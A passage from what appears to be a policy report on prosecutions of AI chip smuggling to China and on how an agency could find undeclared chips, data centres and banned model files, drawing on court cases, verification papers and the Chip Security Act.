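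### What gave the other smugglers away

Three weeks before the Gatekeeper announcement, agents arrested four people over a smaller scheme based in Florida. Prosecutors allege that they bought chips through Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never handled a property deal, and sent them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The indictment covers four exports. Two delivered 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved ten supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s.

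Prosecutors also traced more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. But the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) leaves out how investigators first learned of the group. An informant may have told them, or a supplier may have become suspicious of an estate agency buying supercomputers.

Records play a larger part in a case from October 2026, in which agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a computer company near Los Angeles, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China. His shipping papers allegedly named customers in Malaysia and Singapore, where buyers did not need a licence at the time. He once ordered 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million, and a packing list showed them going to Kuala Lumpur. An associate then allegedly emailed a Malaysian official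 that all 27 had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). Prosecutors also cite bank records, including more than $176 million that two Malaysian shipping firms paid Lui's company in 2024. If the allegations are true, the size of that sum suggests that the scheme ran for a long time before anyone stopped it.

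The biggest case involves servers from a manufacturer widely believed to be Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, a Californian company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the company, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw; a sales manager in its Taiwan office, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang; and a broker, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. The prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and had many of them repacked in unmarked boxes for China. According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, they specifically allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, though press reports often treat the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled.

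This case shows how smugglers could fool an inspector. BIS officers conduct end-use checks, visiting foreign buyers to see whether goods are at the location listed in the export papers. Before one such check in December 2025, Sun and another broker allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers, then used a hair dryer to loosen the serial-number stickers on real servers and moved them to the dummies. Sun then answered the officer's questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Supermicro's own compliance team had earlier counted 2,107 servers, which prosecutors allege were also dummies.

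Surveillance cameras recorded the work with the hair dryer, which gave prosecutors unusually good evidence, but it is less clear what first led them to the scheme. A sticker on an empty case can fool an inspector who only reads serial numbers. Inspections would be harder to cheat if inspectors also switched the machines on.

Sun pleaded guilty in autumn 2026 to four counts, including conspiring to break export controls and obstructing justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. He is due to be sentenced in September 2027, and his plea agreement requires him to provide information and testify if prosecutors ask. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond, while Chang is still a fugitive. Supermicro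 is not a defendant and denies knowing about the scheme.

### Companies as informers

Supermicro also claims credit for exposing smugglers. ServerNews' *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA* reports the company's claim that its cooperation with the authorities in Taiwan led them to seize 50 servers that buyers had obtained by fraud after a sale to an authorised reseller. Nvidia says more broadly that its checks on customers have led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers. Both companies have an interest in looking vigilant, and neither statement shows how often they have turned down or reported a suspicious sale.

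There is better evidence that a supplier's checks can stop a sale. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with conspiring to send servers to China through false buyers in Thailand. English allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, of which 600 had chips that needed a licence. One company's compliance controls stopped the purchase, and an order for another 500 servers also failed. Gerut, who describes the case from court records, does not name the company.

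Messages between the three men, if genuine, would help show that they knew the trade was illegal. When Kelly drafted a pitch that mentioned buyers in China, Zheng allegedly told him to remove every reference to the country because it would attract the government's attention, and added, "We just talk about it, no one can hold it as evidence against us." Prosecutors are using the conversation as evidence of conspiracy, a charge that does not require the servers to have reached China.

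Suppliers are well placed to spot smuggling because they see the order before the chips leave and can ask to meet the customer. But they lose a sale if they refuse the order. Greg Thomas, whose company ChainSentry tracks unofficial chip sales, told Gerut that the problem comes down to money that is "just too good". He was talking about smugglers, but salespeople who earn commission may be tempted too.

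People inside a smuggling scheme often know more about it than the supplier does. In 2025, Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would pay insiders for reporting smuggling. BIS would run a confidential reporting programme, and informants could receive 10 to 30 per cent of any fine collected as a result of their information. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, already pays informants a share in that range.

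Under such a rule, an employee who had exposed the Applied Materials shipments could have received between $25 million and $76 million, enough to tempt many people to report an employer. But the reward depends on the government collecting a fine, and a shell company may have no money left to pay it. A warehouse worker who reported Hao Global might have received very little, unless the government also paid rewards from the chips and cash it seized.

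Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites the Gatekeeper case as a reason to reward informants. He told The Wire China that the informant had acted "out of the goodness of their heart", although the criminal complaint does not identify the source or the motive. The tip came after at least one large shipment had reached Hong Kong. A reward might have brought the tip sooner, but rewards would probably also bring more false reports for a small agency to check.

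### How much gets through?

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers bring into China. The figure often cited in policy debates, 140,000 for 2024, is the median estimate from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The estimate is based on indirect public evidence and ranges from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

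A rough comparison with Gatekeeper shows how much depends on that range. Hsu agreed to pay around $160 million for some 7,000 chips, or about $23,000 each. At that price, the $50 million the government seized would equal at most 2,200 chips, and probably fewer because part of it was cash.

| Estimate of chips smuggled in 2024 | Gatekeeper seizures as a share |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22 per cent |
| 140,000 | 1.6 per cent |
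| 300,000 | 0.7 per cent |

The seizures date from 2025, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of scale. Including the smaller shipments that agents stopped in Florida would hardly change it. A single operation would have significantly reduced the trade if the lowest estimate were right, but it had little effect on smuggling as a whole if the median is right.

The Supermicro case makes the lowest estimate hard to believe, at least for 2025. Lui allegedly paid about $280,000 per server. At that price, and with eight chips per server, the $510 million worth of servers allegedly diverted in less than a month that spring would contain over 14,000 chips. The number would be lower if many of the servers held the newer, more expensive B200, but it would still be very large for one group in that time.

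Even so, smuggling on this scale may not be enough to build a leading Chinese AI system. Leading developers now use clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, and Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that schemes like Gatekeeper probably could not supply that many. He thought the chips were more likely to help research institutions or military users who run simulations on smaller clusters. But small shipments would also matter under a ban with a limit as low as MIRI's 16 chips, since the Atlanta shipment alone contained 256, or 16 times that limit.

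### The size of the force

Reliable figures for the number of BIS agents and end-use checks in 2026 are hard to find. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million and 1,077 positions for BIS in fiscal year 2027, which Gerut reports would double the workforce devoted to export controls. That implies a current staff of around 540, many of whom issue licences or write rules. The staff also has to cover Russia, Iran and every other controlled technology, from machine tools to missile parts.

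Congress has approved an extra $44 million to combat illegal exports, and BIS can hire export control officers for Taiwan and Finland. But new staff can't immediately replace experienced ones. Employees have been leaving BIS steadily since the start of 2025, according to The Wire China, and the administration reportedly forced out two officials who had worked to limit China's technological progress. Smuggling investigations take years, so when agents leave, BIS may lose much of what they knew about a case.

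Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security described BIS as suffering from "chronic underresourcing". According to CyberScoop, he observed that a single shipment of advanced chips can cost more than the agency's annual enforcement budget. Smugglers can therefore far outspend the agency, though that doesn't mean it should match their spending. Heim accepts that some smuggling will always continue, because stopping all of it would cost more than it was worth.

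Technology can reduce the number of staff the government needs. The government has reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments of AI chips to see where they go (The Tech Portal, *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in*, 2026), and the proposed Chip Security Act would require a form of location verification on the chips themselves. A tracker can show that a server has left Malaysia for China, but someone still has to stop it on the way or find a suspect within reach of an American court.

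### Police and customs in Asia

Many of the suspects are outside the United States, as is most of the smuggling route between the first buyer and China, so the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) depends on foreign governments that may not share its aims.

Taiwan has gone furthest in prosecuting suspects itself. EconoTimes reports that prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people in August 2026 in a case involving 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, and that 74 of the servers had allegedly reached China. Taiwanese authorities are also investigating Supermicro's local office and detained four people who worked for the company there. The company says it gave investigators access to the employees' workstations and devices, but denies that this was a raid.

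Since July 2025, anyone who exports high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia, or moves them through the country, has needed a Malaysian permit. Mondaq's *Post-Recission* explains that the government used a "catch-all" provision of an existing trade law rather than passing a new one. Malaysian officers can now investigate shipments without a permit as an offence under Malaysian law. But the rule doesn't stop Chinese companies from using chips that stay in Malaysia. In one reported case, engineers carried 80 terabytes of training data to Malaysia, trained models in data centres there and planned to take the results home.

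In February 2025, Singapore's prosecutors used fraud law to charge three men with deceiving server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. A government that does not want to enforce another country's export controls can still punish someone for lying to a company on its territory, if it can prove the lie.

The Chinese authorities have reason to restrict Nvidia imports, since they want domestic companies to buy Chinese chips. After the US government decided to allow H200 sales, Chinese regulators reportedly discussed making buyers explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. Such a requirement might reduce demand for smuggled chips, but it would not help BIS find smugglers.

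Since November 2026 the United States has put more pressure on transit countries. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), BIS will monitor whether they tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tougher licence rules. These threats may persuade a trading hub to investigate more cases, but they may also encourage it to switch suppliers once another company can match Nvidia.

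### When the rules keep changing

On 8 December 2025, the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, and Ganjei called the smuggled chips "the building blocks of AI superiority". Many of them were Nvidia H200s. Later that day, Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell H200s to China, which meant Chinese companies would soon be able to buy them with a licence.

The change did not make Hsu's conduct legal. Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a former National Security Council official, told CyberScoop that prosecutors still had to enforce the law as it stood at the time of the offence. She added that smugglers supply unknown users whom the government can't monitor, while licensed sales at least leave it some control. Both points are sound. Courts routinely punish people for importing without a licence goods that others import with one.

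Deterrence also depends on whether people expect the rule to last. A smuggler who thinks Washington will soon permit the same sale may expect prosecutors to lose interest and judges to be lenient. An employee may see less reason to report a colleague over a chip that the president has approved for export. There is no good measure of either effect. But legal sales also reduce the incentive to smuggle, because they cut the premium that buyers pay smugglers.

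The administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips from Nvidia and AMD to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. That is more than six times the median estimate of the number smuggled in all of 2024. Some of the approved chips may not have reached customers, but licensing decisions probably affected how much American computing power China could get in those six months much more than policing did. Smugglers could still sell Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which remained banned.

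The rules for third countries have also changed. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a worldwide licence requirement. The Trump administration abandoned it in May, days before it was due to take effect, and issued a replacement only in November 2026. In between, companies in countries such as Singapore could buy advanced chips without a licence and rent them to Chinese customers.

The new rule requires licences for most exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. If it had been in force earlier, Lui would have needed to persuade BIS as well as his suppliers that the customers in Malaysia and Singapore were real. BIS has also blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips over two years. Megaspeed denies sending any of them to China. Authorities had investigated the company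 for over two years before BIS blacklisted it, and Nvidia had stopped selling to it in June 2025.

The rule also restricts exports, for the first time, according to who will use the chips remotely. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows, or has reason to know, that a data centre anywhere in the world provides Chinese-based companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, that many chips could complete a 10²⁴-operation training run, which the MIRI draft forbids, in about five and a half weeks. The rule is meant to slow down China's largest developers, and a ban on all training runs of that size would need a far lower threshold.

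Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the same rule formally removed the Biden administration's export control on model weights. The Trump administration had already declined to enforce it. BIS agents now have a growing number of offences to investigate when someone moves chips, but no longer have one written specifically for the model weights those chips produce.

### Lawful goods and banned ones

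Every chip in these cases started as a legal product, and the offence lay in where it was sent. Hsu bought his from Lenovo, and the Southeast Asian buyer in the Supermicro case ordered from a listed American company. The smugglers therefore had to lie to honest businesses, which created false invoices and customs forms. They also had to deal with people who could refuse a sale or call BIS.

A treaty like MIRI's would preserve much of this for chips, because Nvidia could keep selling them to declared facilities and a secret buyer would still have to deceive someone. But someone who passes on a banned model doesn't have to deal with an honest seller. He can copy the weights from another offender, who has a strong reason to keep quiet, and customs officers will have no crate to inspect.

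The export cases also provide little evidence about how to pursue developers. None of the defendants described here is accused of training a model, and their customers were mostly in China, where American agents could not arrest them and owning the chips was generally not a crime. A worldwide ban would make those customers offenders too, which could deter some of them, but only if Chinese police were willing to look for them.

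## How could an agency find hidden chips and data centres?

The smuggling cases involved goods in transit, which suppliers, couriers and customs officers handle along the way. To enforce a ban, an agency would also have to find chips that are already installed and running. Its investigators would probably begin with paperwork, which is cheap to check and covers the whole country, and leave searches of buildings until last because they are slow and intrusive.

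### Declarations

A duty to declare chips makes a determined cheat much easier to prosecute, though it won't catch him, since he won't report his chips. If owners must register every set of chips above a limit, as the MIRI draft proposes for anything over 16 H100-equivalents, then holding an unregistered set is an offence whatever the owner uses it for. The register also narrows the search, because investigators who find a building full of servers can check whether anyone has reported it.

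An owner could also declare a site and then use part of it for forbidden training. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore give inspectors two tasks: to confirm that declared computing was what the owner said it was, and to confirm that no undeclared computing took place.

One way to check a declared site is to count chip-hours, a chip-hour being one chip running for one hour. At the speed assumed earlier, 400 trillion operations a second, a training run at the MIRI draft's limit needs

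10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 694,000 chip-hours

A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours a month, so the forbidden run would use less than 1 per cent of them. Inspectors would have to account for over 99 per cent of the site's chip-hours to rule out such a run.

Inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work on other computers and see whether the results match. An earlier MIRI paper, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), considers this difficult between rival states because both would have to trust the computers that do the checking. A national agency inspecting companies in its own country would have less trouble, though the companies would still worry about leaks of their code.

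### Sales and supply records

Investigators can compare the register with what the manufacturers sold. In principle this works for a site of any size, even a single server, because every chip is made in one of a few factories.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than relying on searches for secret data centres. They expect hidden sites to be hard to detect, and they expect developers to get better at spreading one training run across many sites, so that no single building needs to be conspicuous. An agency would first locate all the chips, through declarations and visits or by monitoring the factories, and then keep track of every one.

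The first step is the weak point, because many chips are already missing from any records an agency could obtain. The median estimate is that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024. That would be enough for 140 clusters of 1,000 chips, each able to reach the MIRI draft's training limit in about a month. Records also go out of date when a company resells its servers, claims to have scrapped them or goes bankrupt.

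Records of other purchases can help an agency find larger sites. One published design for a cluster of 8,192 chips uses 292 network switches, specialised equipment with its own invoices. Smaller sites are harder to find this way because two eight-chip servers need hardly any switches.

### Electricity data

Data centre operators can avoid paperwork much more easily than they can avoid using power. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 70 megawatts for the chips alone and 150 megawatts with the rest of the servers and the network, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Multiplying that last figure by the number of chips at a smaller site gives a rough estimate of the demand an electricity company would see.

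| H100s at the site | Power for the chips | Power with overheads | Average American homes using the same power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 24 kilowatts | 20 |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 1.5 megawatts | 1,250 |
| 16,000 | 11 megawatts | 24 megawatts | 20,000 |
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 150 megawatts | 125,000 |

Anyone connecting a 150-megawatt site to the grid needs the grid operator's help. The operator has to plan for the load and usually build new equipment, so an agency could learn of the site well before it opened. An owner with private generators could avoid the grid, but would need large and regular supplies of fuel.

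A site with 1,000 chips is much harder to find. Its electricity company would know about the demand, but a factory or hospital can use as much power. A site with 16 chips would be almost unnoticeable, because it draws 24 kilowatts, about as much as three or four home chargers for electric cars.

An agency can also learn little from electricity data about what the machines are doing. Bitcoin mines and lawful data centres run day and night too. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would probably struggle to identify the work from power use, even inside a known data centre, if the owner was trying to deceive them.

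### Satellite and thermal images

Ordinary satellite photographs are most useful while a large site is under construction, when they can show the foundations, electrical substation and rows of cooling equipment. They are much less useful if the owner moves into an existing building. Teague and colleagues consider a data centre inside an ordinary industrial building one of the easiest to hide, because deliveries and staff attract little attention there. They add that a site in a mine would be easier to maintain than one under water.

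Thermal images would reveal large sites more easily than small ones. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses ends up as heat, but the sun heats buildings too. The thermal camera on Landsat 8, an American satellite, records the ground in squares about 100 metres across. In full sun, at a kilowatt per square metre, each square receives around 10 megawatts. A site with 100,000 H100s gives off 15 times as much heat as that, while 1,000 chips give off 15 per cent as much and 16 chips about a quarter of 1 per cent.

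Satellites could look for the heat that data centres give off. Images taken at night avoid interference from sunlight, and newer satellites see more detail. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite, can distinguish objects 3.5 metres across by day or night. But cooling systems blow much of the heat into the air, clouds can block the view, and other buildings, such as bakeries and laundries, also give off heat. Baker and colleagues list satellite images among the "less robust" methods that could supplement their main ones.

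Remote sensing can find the largest sites, but an agency has to rely on records and informants to find the smallest. Mid-sized sites are the most worrying, because a site with a thousand chips is enough for a serious violation of the MIRI draft but does not stand out among ordinary businesses.

### Could a state hide one under the sea?

Teague and colleagues studied whether a state could avoid detection by putting a data centre on the seabed. They reviewed existing underwater projects, worked out what a site with 100,000 H100s would need, and estimated how well various sensors could detect it. They did not build equipment or test any sensors.

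An underwater site for 100,000 chips would need 150 to 200 megawatts and perhaps 75 to 100 capsules. Existing projects are much smaller. Microsoft kept a capsule of 864 servers off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. It used 240 kilowatts and contained none of the graphics chips that AI developers use. Less than 1 per cent of the servers failed, about an eighth of the usual rate on land, but Microsoft formally ended the project in 2024. Highlander, a Chinese company, runs the only commercial sites. Its site near Shanghai, which is only partly submerged, was running at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026.

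Power and cooling are manageable for an undersea data centre, according to the study. Undersea cables already carry far more electricity than it would need, and seawater is a good coolant. Repairs are the main obstacle. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Some common faults need a technician to unplug or clean a network connector, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule. A state could install many spare parts and connections instead, but it would pay heavily for them and still lose time.

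The study found that heat would rarely give such a site away. The average warming of water flowing past it is roughly

warming = heat output ÷ (heat capacity of the water × speed × width × depth)

The study assumes that 150 megawatts of heat is released into a calm lake, where water flows at 5 millimetres a second through a section 300 metres wide and 35 metres deep. Water has a heat capacity of 4.18 million joules per cubic metre per degree, so the lake would warm by about 0.7 °C, or by up to 2.4 °C in summer, when only the top layer mixes. A satellite might detect this warming. In most open coastal water, faster currents would keep the warming below the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 °C.

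Sound is slightly more promising. Transformers hum at twice the frequency of the electricity supply, and the study estimates that a listening buoy could pick up the hum from 5 to 20 kilometres away. The buoy would usually have to be inside the other state's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometres from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so investigators would probably still need an underwater drone with sonar to confirm a find.

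The best chance of detection comes earlier, when the state has to build the capsules and connect them to the shore. About 60 ships worldwide can lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can handle the heavy power cables required. Commercial ships carry transponders that report their position, and radar satellites can help spot ships that have switched theirs off. Frequent maintenance visits might also reveal a site after it opens.

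These are rough estimates, and many of the specifications come from vendors. The sound estimate could be wrong by 15 decibels in either direction, a factor of about 30 in acoustic power. But the study's main conclusion, that a cheat would probably prefer to stay on land, doesn't depend much on the exact figures. The case for staying on land is even stronger for a small site, since a group with 1,000 chips could rent an ordinary building.

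### How many innocent sites would an agency search?

Even an accurate sensor produces mostly false alarms when very few sites are illicit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has 5,000 buildings that could hold a large undeclared facility, and that 5 of them do. A sensor that catches 95 per cent of the illicit sites and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would flag about 5 illicit sites and 50 innocent ones.

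- Illicit sites flagged: 5 × 0.95 ≈ 5
- Innocent sites flagged: 4,995 × 0.01 ≈ 50

The agency would therefore search about 50 innocent sites to find the 5 illicit ones. Each flagged building would have only about a 9 per cent chance of being illicit, so a judge might well refuse a search warrant.

A second check would help a great deal. If investigators also looked at purchase records, with the same error rates, they would be left with four or five illicit sites and an average of 0.5 innocent ones. This assumes that the two checks' errors are unrelated. A bitcoin mine owned through a shell company, for example, could look suspicious on both its electricity bill and its purchase records.

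The problem grows as the legal limit falls, because many more buildings could hold the forbidden equipment. With a limit of 16 chips, a large country might have a million such buildings, and a sensor that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them would produce 10,000 false alarms.

### Whistleblowers and informants

People who know about a site can tell investigators both where it is and what it is for, which electricity records cannot do. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and note that both have plenty of precedent. Baker and colleagues consider both relatively simple but uncertain, because success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

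A simple model shows why numbers matter. If each of *n* insiders has an independent chance *p* of reporting the site, then

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each insider independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing a project, one with 200 insiders has an 87 per cent chance of exposure, and one with five has only a 5 per cent chance. Real insiders are not independent, because an organiser will choose people he trusts and they will influence one another. Even so, informants, like sensors, seem much better at exposing large projects than small ones.

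Rewards and protection can make each person more likely to talk. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report smuggling and protect them from retaliation. The Senate passed the bill on 20 May 2026 and sent it to the House, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. But the bill covers breaches of export law, so someone who reported a secret training run on legally bought chips would get nothing.

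### Inspection

Inspectors on site can in principle find any number of chips, however small. Scher and Thiergart point out that states could start inspecting immediately, without new technology. Inspectors would count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to make sure none left.

Inspectors who only count servers can mistake dummies like those alleged in the Supermicro case for real ones, but switching on a small random sample would usually expose them. If a tenth of 2,107 servers were dummies, a sample of 30 would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one.

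Advance notice weakens an inspection because it gives the owner time to move equipment or tidy it up. Inspectors need to arrive at random times or at very short notice. Rehman (2026) argues for this in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, using nuclear inspections as the model.

Visits would still leave gaps, because a data centre could comply on the day and start a forbidden run a week later. Inspectors could therefore leave equipment behind, such as power meters or devices that monitor the traffic between chips. Scher and Thiergart are especially interested in limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, which takes little data, but it would be of little use in a larger training run, where chips constantly exchange huge amounts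 of data. The agency would have to keep monitoring the cables, but it would not have to see the owner's code.

### Checking a chip's location by its response time

Visiting every site would take many inspectors, so several proposals would have chips help verify their own location. A server in a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. The chip signs the reply with its own secret digital key to prove its identity.

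Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, and no reply can arrive faster than that. The signal has to go there and back, so

maximum distance = (response time ÷ 2) × 200 kilometres per millisecond

A chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of it. The chip is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and equipment adds delays. These delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

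Suppose the server is in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply, and a reply within 10 milliseconds would show that the chip was not in Shenzhen. A reply within 10 milliseconds to a server in Hanoi would not rule out Shenzhen, which is only about 870 kilometres from Hanoi. An agency would therefore need several servers, including some close to the borders it cared about.

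The method can show that a chip has probably not left a region, but not which building it is in. This helps protect owners' privacy, but it also means that the method would not reveal whether 1,000 chips sold to different customers had ended up in the same warehouse.

Scher and Thiergart identify the secret key as the main security problem, because anyone who extracted it from a chip could make another machine answer in the chip's place. A smuggler could also leave the chip disconnected so that it never replied. A missing reply would at least give investigators a reason to visit, but chips also stop replying when they break down or sit in storage.

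### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require American companies to check where their AI chips are after export. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the House on 15 May 2025 with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and others. The House Foreign Affairs Committee sent an amended version to the full House on 26 March 2026 (Congressional Budget Office, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026) by a vote of 42 to 0 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*).

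The bill was still not law in early December 2026. Its supporters had spent months trying to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* quoted unnamed sources as saying that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include it in the final version. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, and the White House could ask for late changes. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the administration had discussed the measure with lawmakers without endorsing it.

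Huizenga's text for the defence bill, published in June as the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), shows what the law would probably require, although the final wording may differ. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue a rule requiring advanced data-centre chips to have a "chip security mechanism" when a company exports or transfers them abroad. The mechanism could be periodic audits at the customer's site, regular statements by a trusted company that it still has all its chips, or the response-time check, so it need not be inside the chip.

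The department could require companies to supply the location and user of each exported chip, and keep a record of both. It could also require them to report any chip whose location they failed to confirm, after allowing time for repairs. Anyone who broke the rules would face penalties under the 2018 export-control act.

CBO expects BIS to need about ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million up to 2031. Ten seems very few if many chips fail their checks. If companies tracked a million chips and 1 per cent could not be located because of ordinary faults, there would be 10,000 cases to sort out, or 1,000 for each new employee.

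The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposes the bill. In March 2026 it called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, it has also argued that "complex, costly, and unproven" features would damage trust in American chips. Foreign customers may not want equipment that reports to the US government. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* adds that location checks could give hackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. Nvidia has also played down the need for tracking, describing known smuggling as insignificant compared with the computing power China already has.

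Supporters reply that the technology exists. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, Dorsey (2026) writes that developers have already demonstrated response-time checks on H100s. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put it in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, concluded in September that the response-time check would also be the cheapest of the permitted methods.

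The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that supports the bill, argues that the checks protect customers' privacy. It also expects them to increase exports, because BIS could approve more sales if it knew that the chips would stay where the buyer said.

The claim that tracking chips is infeasible has become hard to defend. Shortly before the reported deal on the defence bill, Nvidia announced that specialised cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of chips for US government audits. That makes tracking practical for cooperative customers, but doesn't prove that it would work against an owner who tampered with the software. The security objection is stronger, because hackers could target any function that outsiders can contact. Huizenga's text says that the department need not impose anything that would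 "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, so the security risk would depend largely on how the department designed the rule.

The act would have large gaps as a tool for enforcing a ban. It would exempt chips inside the United States, where the leading American developers have many of theirs. Nor would it direct the department to require physical changes to the chips or a remote off switch, so BIS might learn that a server had gone to China but be unable to disable it.

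Foster plans to propose much stricter rules next year. Under his plan, operators would need a licence for advanced chips, and each chip would have to check its licence before going online. The government could then shut down unlicensed computing remotely, at least on chips that connect to a network. An abusive government or a successful hacker could also use that power against lawful owners.

### How much confidence do the verification papers justify?

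Scher and Thiergart conclude that countries could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, even if they needed to do so very soon. But they assume strong political will and cooperation from the countries under inspection, and warn that most of the technical methods still need years of research. They are optimistic about the near term largely because inspectors who can physically enter a data centre can do without much of the missing technology.

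Drawing on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, and two use external devices that monitor network traffic or physical signs such as power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence services. They argue that a full version of each layer could verify compliance by itself, so states that used all six would have plenty of backup. But Baker and colleagues think cheats could probably get round the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. The three that depend on people could offer some assurance with little preparation.

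Combining layers of detection improves the odds of catching a violation. If each of the six layers independently missed 30 per cent of violations, only 0.07 per cent would escape all of them. In practice the layers would share weaknesses. A government that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews, and probably make foreign intelligence work harder. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", which seems to overstate the independence of the three available now.

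Both papers are mainly about states checking on other states. A national agency policing its own territory would have some advantages. It could demand records from electricity companies and chip sellers, and a private group would have fewer ways than a government to silence witnesses.

But neither paper claims that an agency could find sites near the MIRI draft's 16-chip limit. Baker and colleagues analyse only cases where thousands of chips run for several months. Scher and Thiergart warn that states may have to monitor fairly small data centres too, because developers could link them for one large run. Their example of a small-to-medium site still has 5,000 chips, about 300 times the limit.

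## How can police find a banned model once it is a file?

A finished model draws no power until somebody runs it, so most methods for finding data centres cannot find a file on a drive. The closest thing to a law against such files is the UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026 and makes it an offence to possess an AI model made to produce child sexual abuse images. When ministers announced the plan in February 2025, the Home Office expected the UK to be the first country with such a law, according to the BBC's *AI-generated child sex abuse images targeted with new laws*.

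### The British offence

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating these images, which can be a program, electronic information or a service. The offence therefore covers a weights file on a laptop as well as a website that sells access to a model running elsewhere. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, and directors or managers who consent to a company's offence are also guilty.

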